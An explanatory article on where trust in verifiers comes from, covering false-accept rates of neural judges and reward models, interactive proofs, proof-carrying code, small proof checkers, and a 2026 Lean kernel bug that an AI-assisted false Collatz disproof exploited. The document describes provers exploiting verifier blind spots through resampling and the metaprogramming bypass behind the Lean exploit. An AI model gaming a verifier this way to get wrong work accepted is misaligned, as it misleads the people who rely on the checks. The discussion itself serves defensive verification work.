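# Where trust in a neural verifier comes from when there is no small trusted checker

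## What a verifier promises and what must be trusted

In computer science, a verifier is whatever decides whether to accept a piece of work, such as a proof, a program, or an answer to a question. The prover is whatever produces the work and submits it. The prover may be mistaken or dishonest, but people can use its work without trusting it if the verifier is good enough.

Some verifiers are small programs. A proof assistant (software for writing mathematics in a formal language) checks every proof step with a core program called the kernel, which may be only a few thousand lines long. People can read a kernel line by line, test it, or write another one from scratch and compare the two. Other verifiers are trained neural networks, such as a reward model, which gives each answer a score, or a language model acting as judge, which reads an answer and writes a verdict. A neural verifier can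 have billions of learned weights, which no one can read the way a programmer reads code.

Neural verifiers are widely used anyway, mostly because formal checkers don't apply to work in ordinary language. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the factors that contributed to gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This leaves the question of what justifies relying on the verdict of a network that nobody can inspect.

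### A conference schedule

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer has fixed records of when each speaker and room is free, and turns the claim into a finite list of requirements: every session must fit the recorded availability, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. Suppose the schedule has Lee giving the keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organizer can reject the schedule by comparing those two entries, whatever explanation the model gives.

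Here the model is the prover and the organizer is the verifier. The list of requirements is the specification, the exact statement of what the work is supposed to satisfy. This specification is too weak because it permits back-to-back sessions. Even if the organizer checked every requirement correctly, a schedule that leaves Lee no time to walk between two buildings would pass.

A verifier is sound if it rejects wrong work, whoever produced it, and complete if it accepts right work that is properly presented. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is sound.

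The trusted base is everything that must be right for an acceptance to carry its stated guarantee. For the schedule, it includes the availability records, the list of requirements and the organizer's reading of the times, but not the model or its arguments. Trusted bases tend to be larger than the verifier itself. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a record format that would let an auditor re-check the claims of AI agents, and is unusually explicit about the format's assumptions: an honest registry of sources, unbroken cryptography, and checking code that no attacker has altered. If an adversary fabricates a source at an address it controls, the format preserves evidence of the attack but does not prevent it.

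### Every prover, or the provers in the test set

The strict meaning of soundness comes from the theory of interactive proofs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, a conference paper of 1985, described proofs in which the verifier actively asks questions and may end up convinced of a falsehood, but only with very small probability. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, give the definition in its current form:

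- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every true statement x, the verifier accepts x from P with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Soundness: for every prover P\* and every false statement x, the verifier accepts x from P\* with probability at most δ.

Both ε and δ must be at most 1/3. Completeness needs only one good prover, but soundness must hold against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power, and for each false statement separately. The probability in δ comes from the verifier's own coin flips, so the definition uses no test set and no average over typical inputs.

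People usually measure a neural verifier's false-accept rate by running it on a collection of wrong answers and counting the share it accepts. If that share is 1% and each wrong answer has that chance independently of the others, a prover that submits 200 wrong answers gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. It needs only 69 attempts for a 50% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the verifier or the prover. A verifier might reject every wrong answer to one question but have a blind spot on another that a prover can use repeatedly once it has found it.

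False accepts matter even when nobody is trying to fool the verifier. A common way to get more out of a language model is to sample answers until a verifier accepts one, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false accepts limit what this can achieve, however many samples are drawn. If a model is right once in a thousand tries on a hard problem, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, a thousand tries yield about eleven accepted answers, ten of them wrong. In general, the share of accepted answers that are right is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that an answer is right and t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this expression as a limit on accuracy. More sampling does not change it. For a proof checker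 without bugs, f is zero, so sampling can continue indefinitely without a false accept.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in practice. The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier in its training loop accepted an answer, then had human experts re-grade accepted answers. The experts found that 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight.

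A false-accept rate also belongs to a pairing of verifier and prover, which is easy to forget when someone quotes it as a fact about the verifier. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks with unit tests, taking a much larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs that Vicuna-7B wrote and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a far stronger model. The tests were the same throughout. Presumably the stronger model's wrong programs are closer to right. (Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have the worse false-positive problem, which sounds like the opposite. They are counting the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, and weak models write so many more wrong programs that both findings hold.)

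Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate two goals for training a verifier that reads step-by-step solutions. The weaker goal is a low error rate on solutions from one fixed distribution. To reach error ε with confidence 1 − δ, a learner choosing among H candidate verifiers needs about (ln H + ln 1/δ)/ε labelled examples. This goal falls short of soundness in the strict sense because it gives no security against a prover that responds to feedback. If a model replaces step five after being told it is faulty, the new solution no longer comes from the distribution that the guarantee covers.

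The ambitious goal is a verifier that never accepts a faulty solution. One method achieves this by accepting a solution only when every candidate verifier consistent with the training data would accept it. The correct verifier is assumed to be among those candidates, so no faulty solution gets through. However, when each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to H rather than to its logarithm. A network stored in n bits has up to 2^n possible settings, so the requirement can rise from roughly n examples to roughly 2^n. The logarithm is enough again if every problem has only a few correct solutions, the learner sees all of them, and the set of possible steps is finite, although the guarantee then covers most problems rather than all. Open-ended work in ordinary language seems unlikely to meet those conditions.

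Without a theorem, one can still test whether a verifier's verdicts are accurate on a given kind of question. *Trust but Verify* (2026) does this with language models as both prover and verifier in a protocol modeled on interactive proofs, and it claims only an empirical separation between reliable and unreliable answers. The separation was strong on physics and chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection, accepted answers were hardly more accurate than rejected ones. Near the limit of its ability, a model can reject good arguments and accept flawed ones, so completeness and soundness can fail together.

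### Asking again

An error probability of 1/3 is too high to be useful on its own, but interactive proofs can reduce it by repetition. In a standard example, the prover claims that two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If one is just a relabelling of the other, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin flip, so the prover is right half the time.

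The verifier then repeats the test with a fresh coin and a fresh shuffle. The new coin is independent of everything the prover has seen, so even if the prover adapts, its chance of surviving the next round is again at most 1/2. If every round passes a false claim with probability at most d, whatever happened in earlier rounds, then k rounds in a row pass it with probability at most d^k. Twenty-three rounds of the graph test reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in eight million, the level Shu and colleagues require of the protocols in their benchmark.

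How much repetition helps depends on d. It helps little with the schedule. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, a random spot check misses the conflict 98% of the time, so the organizer would need 149 random checks to push the risk of missing it below 5%, whereas reading the whole list takes only 50. The graph test gets the risk below 5% in five rounds because each question exposes a false claim with probability 1/2.

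Repetition also lowers completeness when checks are fallible. Zhang and colleagues allow the human verifier to make mistakes. If a check is carried out correctly with probability c, the bound on false acceptance in one round rises from d to 1 − c(1 − d). With d = 1/2 and c = 0.9, that bound is 0.55, and getting false acceptance under 1% takes eight rounds instead of seven. A true claim has to pass all eight, and the guaranteed chance of that is only 0.9^8, or 43%.

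Error rates don't necessarily multiply in the same way when the same network is asked k times. Multiplication was valid before because new coins produced a new question that the prover couldn't anticipate. Here the question stays the same, and so does whatever made the wrong answer convincing. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability q of acceptance on any one call. The chance that k calls all accept a wrong answer is then the average of q^k over wrong answers, which can be far larger than the k-th power of the average q. For the 1% verifier, if every wrong answer gets through on 1% of calls, three calls reduce the rate to one in a million. If one wrong answer in a hundred gets through on every call and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however many calls are made.

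Both patterns are possible in principle, so which one holds has to be measured. In a small pilot on code review, Kadaboina called one model three times with its sampling randomness switched off and got three identical verdicts each time. Iyengar sent each of nine calls to a judge picked at random from eight language models and took the majority verdict. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because many wrong answers got past most of the judges (correlated errors). On GPQA the same procedure cut wrong acceptances by a quarter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in their own protocol, a model can serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a bound that holds for every prover strategy.

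### Who vouches for the labels

Every measured rate so far depends on labels marking which answers were wrong, and we need a reason to trust those labels too. Kadaboina describes the resulting regress for code. Measuring a model judge requires ground truth, which comes from test suites, and test suites miss bugs. Improving the ground truth means either writing better tests, which is the job the judge was meant to do, or finding a stronger judge, which would have to be measured in the same way.

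This problem arose in the pilot, where three models from one company voted on whether reference solutions that were supposed to be correct had bugs. They flagged 5% of the solutions from HumanEval and about 42% of those from MBPP, another set of programming tasks. Inspection showed that some of the flagged solutions did contain defects that the tests never exercised, so part of the panel's apparent error, which was eight times higher on MBPP, came from wrong labels. It is unclear how large that part is, because only one person inspected the solutions and the choice of prompts may have favored one dataset.

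Using a model to check the labels can hide the problem. Rao and colleagues gave the accepted answers to two language models as well as to the human experts. On the hardest group, where the experts found 49% wrong, one model marked 24.4% wrong and the other 12.6%. A team relying only on the models would have thought its verifier two to four times better than it was. The learning theory also relies on a trusted source. The 2025 results of Balcan and colleagues assume training labels from a perfect verifier, or correct solutions from a "gold standard reasoner", and their 2026 paper assumes an oracle such as a human expert.

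Trusting a small checker also requires someone to vouch for the kernel, the compiler and the processor. But this chain of trust ends at an object short enough for strangers to read, such as the small proof checker in proof-carrying code. The random spot check of the schedule needs no labels, because its error bound follows from the length of the list and the fairness of the draw. For most neural verifiers, the chain ends at a set of human judgments, so the guarantee depends on the quality of those judgments and applies only to the range of inputs they covered.

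That leaves four things to find out about any scheme in which a trained network has the last word:

- What has to be right for an acceptance to mean what it says? Besides the weights, this can include the labels, the prompt and the specification.
- Against which provers does the guarantee hold? It could be all of them, the ones that supplied the test set, or the one that trained against this very verifier.
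- What is the evidence? A theorem, a measurement and a plausible argument about training all get offered, sometimes under the same word, "sound".
- How would an error come to light? A double booking shows up on the day, when Lee is missing from the panel. When a network accepts a flawed derivation, nothing marks that acceptance as different from a correct one, and someone has to go back and check with a better instrument.

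## Proof-carrying code and its 2,700-line checker

Proof-carrying code lets a computer run a program without trusting whoever supplied it. The program comes with a formal proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer (the host) checks the proof before running the program. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced the method and tried it on packet filters, small routines that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether to pass it to an application. Filters run fastest inside the kernel (here the core of an operating system, not of a proof assistant), where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine.

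Interpreters and digital signatures are alternatives to proof-carrying code. An interpreter can check every memory access while the filter runs, but the interpreted filters that Necula and Lee timed were about ten times slower than their proof-carrying ones. A digital signature takes little computation to check, but it only establishes who sent the code, and a trusted sender can sign an unsafe program by mistake.

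### From policy to verdict

The procedure, which Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out more fully in 1997, has four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a procedure that turns machine code into a logical formula (the condition that the producer must prove), the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition listing what the host guarantees whenever it calls the code.
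2. The producer computes the condition for its program, finds a proof, and ships the proof with the machine code.
3. The host computes the condition again, from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the proof establishes that exact formula.
4. If it does, the host runs the code as often as it needs to, with no further checks.

The formula comes from an imaginary version of the processor that gets stuck whenever an instruction would break the policy. Necula and Lee proved that a program never gets stuck on this version if its formula is provable. The real processor has no such safety checks, but it runs such a program the same way, so the checks aren't needed.

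For packet filters, the host puts the packet's address in register r1 and its length in bytes in r2. It guarantees that the length is at least 64, the minimum for an Ethernet packet. It also guarantees that for every i from 0 up to but not including r2, if i is a multiple of 8, the 8-byte word at address r1 + i is readable. Suppose a filter needs the word at offset 64, which shorter packets don't have. It has to check the length first:

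```
1    SUBQ r2, 64, r4     r4 := length - 64
2    BEQ  r4, L1         if r4 = 0, skip the read
3    LDQ  r0, 64(r1)     r0 := word at address r1 + 64
L1   RET                 return
```

The host computes the condition by working backwards. The return adds nothing, because this policy puts no requirement on the final state. The load requires readable(r1 + 64). The branch weakens that to "if r4 ≠ 0, then readable(r1 + 64)", and the subtraction replaces r4 with r2 − 64. The result, for all register values and memory contents, is:

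precondition ⇒ (r2 − 64 ≠ 0 ⇒ readable(r1 + 64))

The producer's proof could go like this:

1. Assume the precondition. Then r2 ≥ 64, so the subtraction doesn't wrap around below zero.
2. Assume r2 − 64 ≠ 0. Then r2 > 64.
3. Apply the host's guarantee about readable words with i = 64. It needs 64 ≥ 0, 64 < r2 and 64 divisible by 8, all of which hold.
4. So readable(r1 + 64) holds, which is what the condition requires.

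In the real encoding each step names the rule it uses. The checker doesn't have to discover that i should be 64, only to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. If someone alters the filter on the way but leaves the proof alone, the outcome depends on what happens to the condition:

| Change to the code | What the precondition must now imply | Result with the old proof |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the branch | readable(r1 + 64) | Rejected. No proof exists, because the packet may be exactly 64 bytes long |
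| Read at offset 72 | r2 − 64 ≠ 0 ⇒ readable(r1 + 72) | Rejected. The guarantee doesn't cover packets of 65 to 72 bytes |
| Read at offset 8 | r2 − 64 ≠ 0 ⇒ readable(r1 + 8) | Rejected, although the code is safe. A new proof would pass |
| Use r5 in place of r4 | Same as before | Accepted, and the code is still safe |

An attacker who alters the code can also replace the proof, but the new proof will pass the checker only if it is valid for the altered code, in which case that code is safe too.

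"Safe" here means only what the policy defines. A filter that picks the wrong packets can still pass the check. The policy restricts only where a word starts, so the read in this example also passes when the packet is 65 bytes long, even though the word at offset 64 extends seven bytes past the end of the packet. This is presumably harmless if the host pads its packet buffers to a multiple of eight bytes, but the proof checker cannot verify that it does.

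Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C. It took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to validate each of their four packet filters, which had between 8 and 47 instructions. One filter ran enough faster than an interpreter to make up for its validation time after 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on their network.

Finding the proofs was harder. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter and sometimes needed a person to supply a fact about arithmetic. Loops require an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and they had to write the one for a 39-instruction checksum routine by hand. The host needn't trust the invariant, because the condition also requires that it holds at the start and that each pass preserves it.

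Linux now checks such extensions with its eBPF verifier, which runs inside the operating system and analyzes the code directly, without a proof from the producer. The verifier rejects some safe programs, which *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) identifies as a significant problem for users. With proof-carrying code, a producer whose safe program is rejected can look for a better proof, without any change to the host's checker.

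### What the 2,668 lines contain

The checker was short, but the host also had to trust the procedure that computes the condition and every axiom in the policy. Necula admitted to choosing the axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as needed. That is risky, because even a rule as simple as a + b − b = a needs a side condition on a machine whose arithmetic wraps around. In a larger system for running Java programs, proof-carrying code reduced the trusted base to 36,000 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java systems.

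Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to build the smallest checker that would still be useful for a real application. Theirs accepts machine code for the Sparc processor with a proof that the code never executes an illegal instruction and never touches memory outside a given range. They counted every line that a user has to trust, leaving out blanks and comments:

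| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Rules of logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How numbers encode Sparc instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Parser | 428 |
| Building and handling proof graphs | 111 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | 167 |
| Main program, input/output, error messages | 97 |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

The first five rows, totaling 1,865 lines, are the specification. The rest is an 803-line C program, of which only 278 lines check proofs. That part can be so short because it treats proof checking as type checking. Each rule of logic becomes a function with a declared type. For example, one function takes a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A, and returns a proof of B. A complete proof is one large expression made of such functions, and the checker computes the expression's type and compares it with the theorem.

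Most of the engineering went into keeping other things out of the trusted base. The researchers wrote their proofs in Twelf, a system that lets users omit details and fills them in automatically. Trusting Twelf to fill in the specification would have added about 5,000 lines to the trusted base. Having Twelf print the complete specification would have avoided that, but someone would have had to read 11,000 lines instead of 1,700. The researchers instead rewrote the specification by hand in a fully explicit style, which added 124 lines.

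The 428-line parser was a similar trade, added so that people could read the specification. The checker stores formulas as graphs, and the specification alone becomes 22,270 nodes, which no one could review. Proofs already arrive as graphs, so they don't go through the parser. Another 55 lines of built-in arithmetic replaced what would have been millions of lines of axioms. The program uses no library functions and makes only two calls to the operating system, one to read its input and one to quit.

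The new design also removed the procedure that computes the condition and any rules about programming languages. The specification describes the processor directly, and the producer has to prove anything else it uses. Definitions that appear only inside a proof don't need to be trusted either, because the checker verifies them. Definitions used to state the theorem must still be trusted, because an error in one means that the proof establishes the wrong theorem.

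The drawback is larger proofs. A sample proof, which covered only preliminary lemmas and not yet any real program, had 4.2 million graph nodes and took about ten seconds to check.

### Two designs for proof assistants

Proof assistants have the same problem on a larger scale. Users want powerful automation, which requires a lot of complicated code, any of which could contain a bug. There are two standard ways to keep such bugs from producing false theorems.

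The first is named after LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues built in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Milner had kept running out of memory in an earlier system because it stored every proof in full. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) explains the solution, which was to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. A theorem is a value of a special type, *thm*, and the programming language's type system ensures that only the inference rules in the kernel can create one. Proof-search programs, called tactics, stay outside the kernel. A faulty tactic may fail to produce the theorem its user wanted, but it can't create a false one.

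The second design is named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath was one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer. The proof assistant writes out the complete proof so that a separate program can check it. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, call this the de Bruijn criterion. They note that the checking program can be small even if the proof runs to several megabytes, because it only has to check that each step follows one of a few logical rules.

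Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that an LCF system gives a sceptic nothing to check independently, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel. With the de Bruijn design, sceptics can write their own checker and trust only that and the logic. Paulson still defends LCF, partly because proofs have grown as fast as computer memory. Proof-carrying code, though, needs the de Bruijn design, because the host has to receive a proof from a stranger and check it for itself, and an LCF *thm* value means something only inside the program that created it.

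### What is still trusted

Even with a tiny checker, the logic has to be consistent. Appel and colleagues show that a single bad axiom can make every statement provable, including false ones. In their system, the host therefore sets the axioms, and the code producer can't add any.

The specification is the largest part of what remains to be trusted. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separates the question of whether something is a theorem from the question of which theorem it is. A machine can answer the first, but the second requires comparing a formula with an idea in someone's head, so a person has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. Paulson is especially critical of proofs about computer security, where researchers have often chosen dubious definitions that favor the result they want. Readable proofs help because a wrong definition tends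 to make the steps depart from the expected reasoning.

A gap in a specification can reduce completeness without affecting soundness. Appel and colleagues described only part of the Sparc's instruction set, and their policy treats any instruction they left out as illegal. The host may therefore reject a safe program that uses one of those instructions.

The compiler that turns the checker's source code into machine code must also be trusted, since a malicious compiler could insert a back door. Pollack proposes using several compilers and comparing the results. Appel and colleagues add that their compiled checker has only 3,900 instructions, few enough for a patient person to read. A newer option is a compiler with its own correctness proof. *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) describes two, CompCert for C and CakeML for a dialect of the language ML.

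Finally, trust depends on the hardware. Pollack concedes that a machine-checked proof, unlike a proof on paper, always depends on empirical knowledge about physical devices. Chips can have faults, such as the division error in the 1994 Pentium that cost Intel nearly half a billion dollars. The specification of the chip can also be wrong, so Appel and colleagues suggest testing theirs by running programs both on a simulator built from it and on a real Sparc.

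How much these risks matter depends on whether the prover is trying to fool the checker. Pollack considered it unlikely that a compiler bug would make a checker accept a bad proof. Appel and colleagues replied that he was assuming nobody would look for such a bug. An adversary can study copies of the checker and the compiler, find an error, and design a proof to exploit it. In several years of use they had never seen Twelf accept an invalid proof, but they didn't count this as a test of its resistance to attack, because nobody had been trying to make it accept one.

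### Why small helps

Appel and colleagues cite an estimate that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a 200,000-line Java system would have about 67 such bugs, and their 2,700-line checker would have 0.9. The comparison is crude, and short programs can still have bugs, as the kernel of the proof assistant Lean has had. The difference in what people can do about the bugs is more important.

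A person can read the whole 2,700-line checker, which isn't true of every prover. According to Pollack, J Moore, a creator of the theorem prover NQTHM, remarked that for some years the program was longer than all the proofs, so anyone who wanted to be sure of its results would have done better to read the proofs.

Necula and Lee thought their checker simple enough that any programmer who distrusted the public version could write another. Two independent checkers are unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both is more credible. But a second checker doesn't protect against mistakes in the specification. Appel and colleagues had only one version of theirs, and it makes up more than two-thirds of what they trust.

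A small enough program can itself be proved correct. Harrison (2023) gives the proof systems Milawa and Candle as examples in *HOL Light from the foundations*. Some program has to check that correctness proof too, so some trust is still needed. Appel and colleagues expected any machine-checked proof about their 2,668-line checker to rest on a larger trusted base than the checker itself, but they still thought such a proof worth having as one more reason to believe the checker is correct.

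### What a neural verifier would need

The packet filter came with a formal specification, which a neural verifier usually lacks. Given only the filter's code, a short program can compute the exact formula that has to be true. No one knows how to write such a program for "this summary is faithful" or "this advice is sound". Proof-carrying code for neural networks also requires someone to first state formally what the network should do.

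The other is a certificate that a simple program can check step by step. The steps in a language model's written reasoning don't come from a fixed list of rules, so it only loosely resembles such a certificate. Deciding whether "it follows that the defendant knew" is a valid step takes the same kind of judgment as deciding the whole case, so breaking the argument into steps may make the checking easier without making the checker any simpler. Relying on that judgment also means the verdict isn't tied to the work the way it was for the filter. Changing the filter's offset from 64 to 72 changes the formula, so the old proof stops working, but a neural judge may not notice when a one-word change to an essay makes its argument fail.

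## The false Collatz disproof that passed two Lean checkers

Lean, the most popular proof assistant, follows the de Bruijn design, so programs other than its own kernel can recheck its proofs. In July 2026 an invalid proof passed both Lean's kernel and a copy of Nanoda, the main independent checker.

The proof was supposed to refute the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no counterexample, so a disproof would have been major news.

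### From disproof to patch

On July 25 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified proof system Candle, published the disproof, which an AI had helped produce. The proof did not contain "sorry", the word Lean uses to mark a missing step. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a small proof of False, the statement that is never true. Lean's rules let anyone derive any statement from False, so the trick had nothing to do with Collatz. The official account is *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean and co-founded the Lean FRO, the organization that develops it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and published a corrected release the same day.

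It was the second such release in a week. The first, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

### The argument that the kernel skipped

Like the 2,700-line checker for machine code, Lean's kernel checks proofs by checking types. An expression is ill-typed if it gives a function an argument of the wrong type, as in taking the square root of a sentence. If the kernel accepts even one ill-typed expression, the types of anything that uses it are unreliable, and so are the theorems, which Lean states as types.

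The bug was in the code for inductive types, which are types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. Some are nested, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees, where "tree" appears inside "list of trees" in its own definition. In *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, ammkrn (Bailey's username) explains that the kernel handles such a definition by temporarily turning it into several types that refer to one another. In the process, an argument that played no part in the stored data could drop out before the kernel had checked its type, so an ill-typed argument could go undetected.

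Lean's front end does check these arguments, so typing the same definition in the ordinary way would have produced an error. Kumar's proof used metaprogramming to bypass the front end, running code that built the definition and passed it directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but De Moura calls this misguided because the front end is untrusted by design and an attacker can bypass it in other ways, such as writing Lean's compiled files directly.

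Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying a name in one kind of expression. The false proof used that kind of expression as the skipped argument, so the old version of Nanoda wrongly accepted the argument.

About a week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen reported the Nanoda bug and it was fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had recently become available.

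### How much a second kernel is worth

In March 2026, de Moura had argued for relying on many independent kernels because they are unlikely to share a bug. Nanoda had already caught an arithmetic bug from 2022, which supported his argument.

The false disproof in July passed two kernels through unrelated bugs, which refutes the version of this argument that says a false proof can pass both only if they share a bug. Suppose each kernel has a 10% chance of containing a usable bug at any given time, independently of the other. Both then have one only 1% of the time, so adding the second kernel makes it ten times less likely that an attack exists. But when both do have one, an attacker can look for the bugs separately and then combine them. That might only double the work, although some pairs of bugs presumably can't be combined in a single proof.

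The rest of the argument still holds, because the attack needed a separate bug in each kernel, and one of those bugs was already fixed when Kumar published. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that Nanoda did not have the same bug as Lean, so anyone who had checked the disproof with an up-to-date copy of Nanoda should have seen it fail. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date.

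Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

How serious each bug was depends on how people check proofs. A program running in the same process as the kernel can already interfere with it by cruder means, so Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that might be dishonest. The user puts the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator runs the untrusted solution in a sandbox, exports the resulting proof as plain data, and has it checked against the trusted statement without loading the solution's code. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the repairs and notes which bugs could get past Comparator when users ran no external checker. These are the ones that were, or may have been, soundness bugs:

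| Repair | What was wrong | Could it get past Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| 14498 | Stray variables in one kind of definition (Hulin's bug) | No |
| 14577 | Unchecked arguments in nested types (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
| 14607 | More stray variables, possibly harmless | No |
| 14609 | A fault in the module system | No |
| 14613 | Failure to recognize some types as propositions | Yes |
| 14616 | Clashes with names that the kernel uses internally | No |

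Current versions of Nanoda reject proofs that exploit either of the two bugs marked "yes". The second kernel was the only remaining automatic defense against those bugs for a user who already followed the recommended procedure.

### A public test for checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs proof checkers on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another. The entries are written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX, a typesetting system.

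Each checker receives 97 invalid proofs that it should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. Another 30 tests are corner cases with no known exploit, so either answer is fine. A checker may decline a test that uses features it doesn't support, and a crash or timeout also counts as declining. Checkers are ranked first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid ones they rejected, and then by how long they take to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

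| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs (97) | Valid proofs (150) | Mathlib, processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, version 4.35.0 | C++ | All rejected | All accepted | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | All rejected | All accepted | 1.1 min |
| Nanoda | Rust | All rejected | 148 accepted, 2 declined | 16.0 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 17.0 min |
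| lean4lean | Lean | All rejected | 143 accepted, 7 rejected | 40.3 min |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 91 rejected, 6 accepted | 148 accepted, 2 declined | None (crashed) |

Altogether, 27 of the 36 accepted no invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six. A perfect score covers only known attacks, and nobody could have written a test for the Collatz bug before someone found it.

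After the July incident, Lean's developers added regression tests for the exploit. One of the 97 invalid proofs is named "nested-unused-param", which matches the description of the bug. The official kernel now rejects it, as do 30 other checkers. Four decline it or run out of time, and one, metalean-fast, still accepts it. The proof can therefore be used to find the same bug in other checkers, including ones that people write later.

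The valid proofs test completeness, and some are very large. One, named "navier-stokes-euler", is a 1.5-gigabyte file. The official kernel takes about 11 minutes of processor time to check it, and nano-lean takes about 16 seconds. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, eight decline it or run out of time, and lean4lean rejects it. Nobody could confirm that the proof is valid by reading so large a file, so its label presumably rests on agreement among the kernels themselves. A person can confirm the labels on small invalid proofs by seeing which rule each one breaks.

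### When a second checker is a copy

Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean itself, with the aim of proving it correct. The Lean Kernel Arena describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because it comes directly from the official C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the July bug, because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official kernel and lacked the same check. Checking the Collatz disproof with lean4lean would therefore have repeated the official kernel's mistake.

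A port protects against mistakes made in writing only one of the two versions, but not against a flaw in the method both follow. It can also add faults of its own. In the Arena, lean4lean rejects seven valid proofs, all of which the official kernel accepts.

Carneiro's correctness proof would have helped more. It didn't yet cover inductive types, but de Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug, because nobody can prove that a kernel with a missing check is sound.

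### Should all of this be in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who co-developed the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the underlying problem is how much Lean's kernel does. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), written two days after the fix, criticizes Lean for building rules for inductive types, including nested ones, into its kernel. It quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". The systems Paulson prefers construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles. This is laborious, but the kernel checks each step, so a mistake in the construction code, which is outside the kernel, can't produce a false theorem. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, has also had several soundness bugs in its built-in rules for recursive functions and pattern matching.

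Paulson also criticizes storing written-out proofs. An LCF system doesn't need to store them, because the programming language protects the kernel. In April, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why not just use Lean?* that Lean keeps its enormous proofs even though its own logic treats all proofs of a statement as equal. The usual defense is that a second program can check a stored proof, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares keeping the proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In July, the second checker accepted the false Collatz disproof, as the first had.

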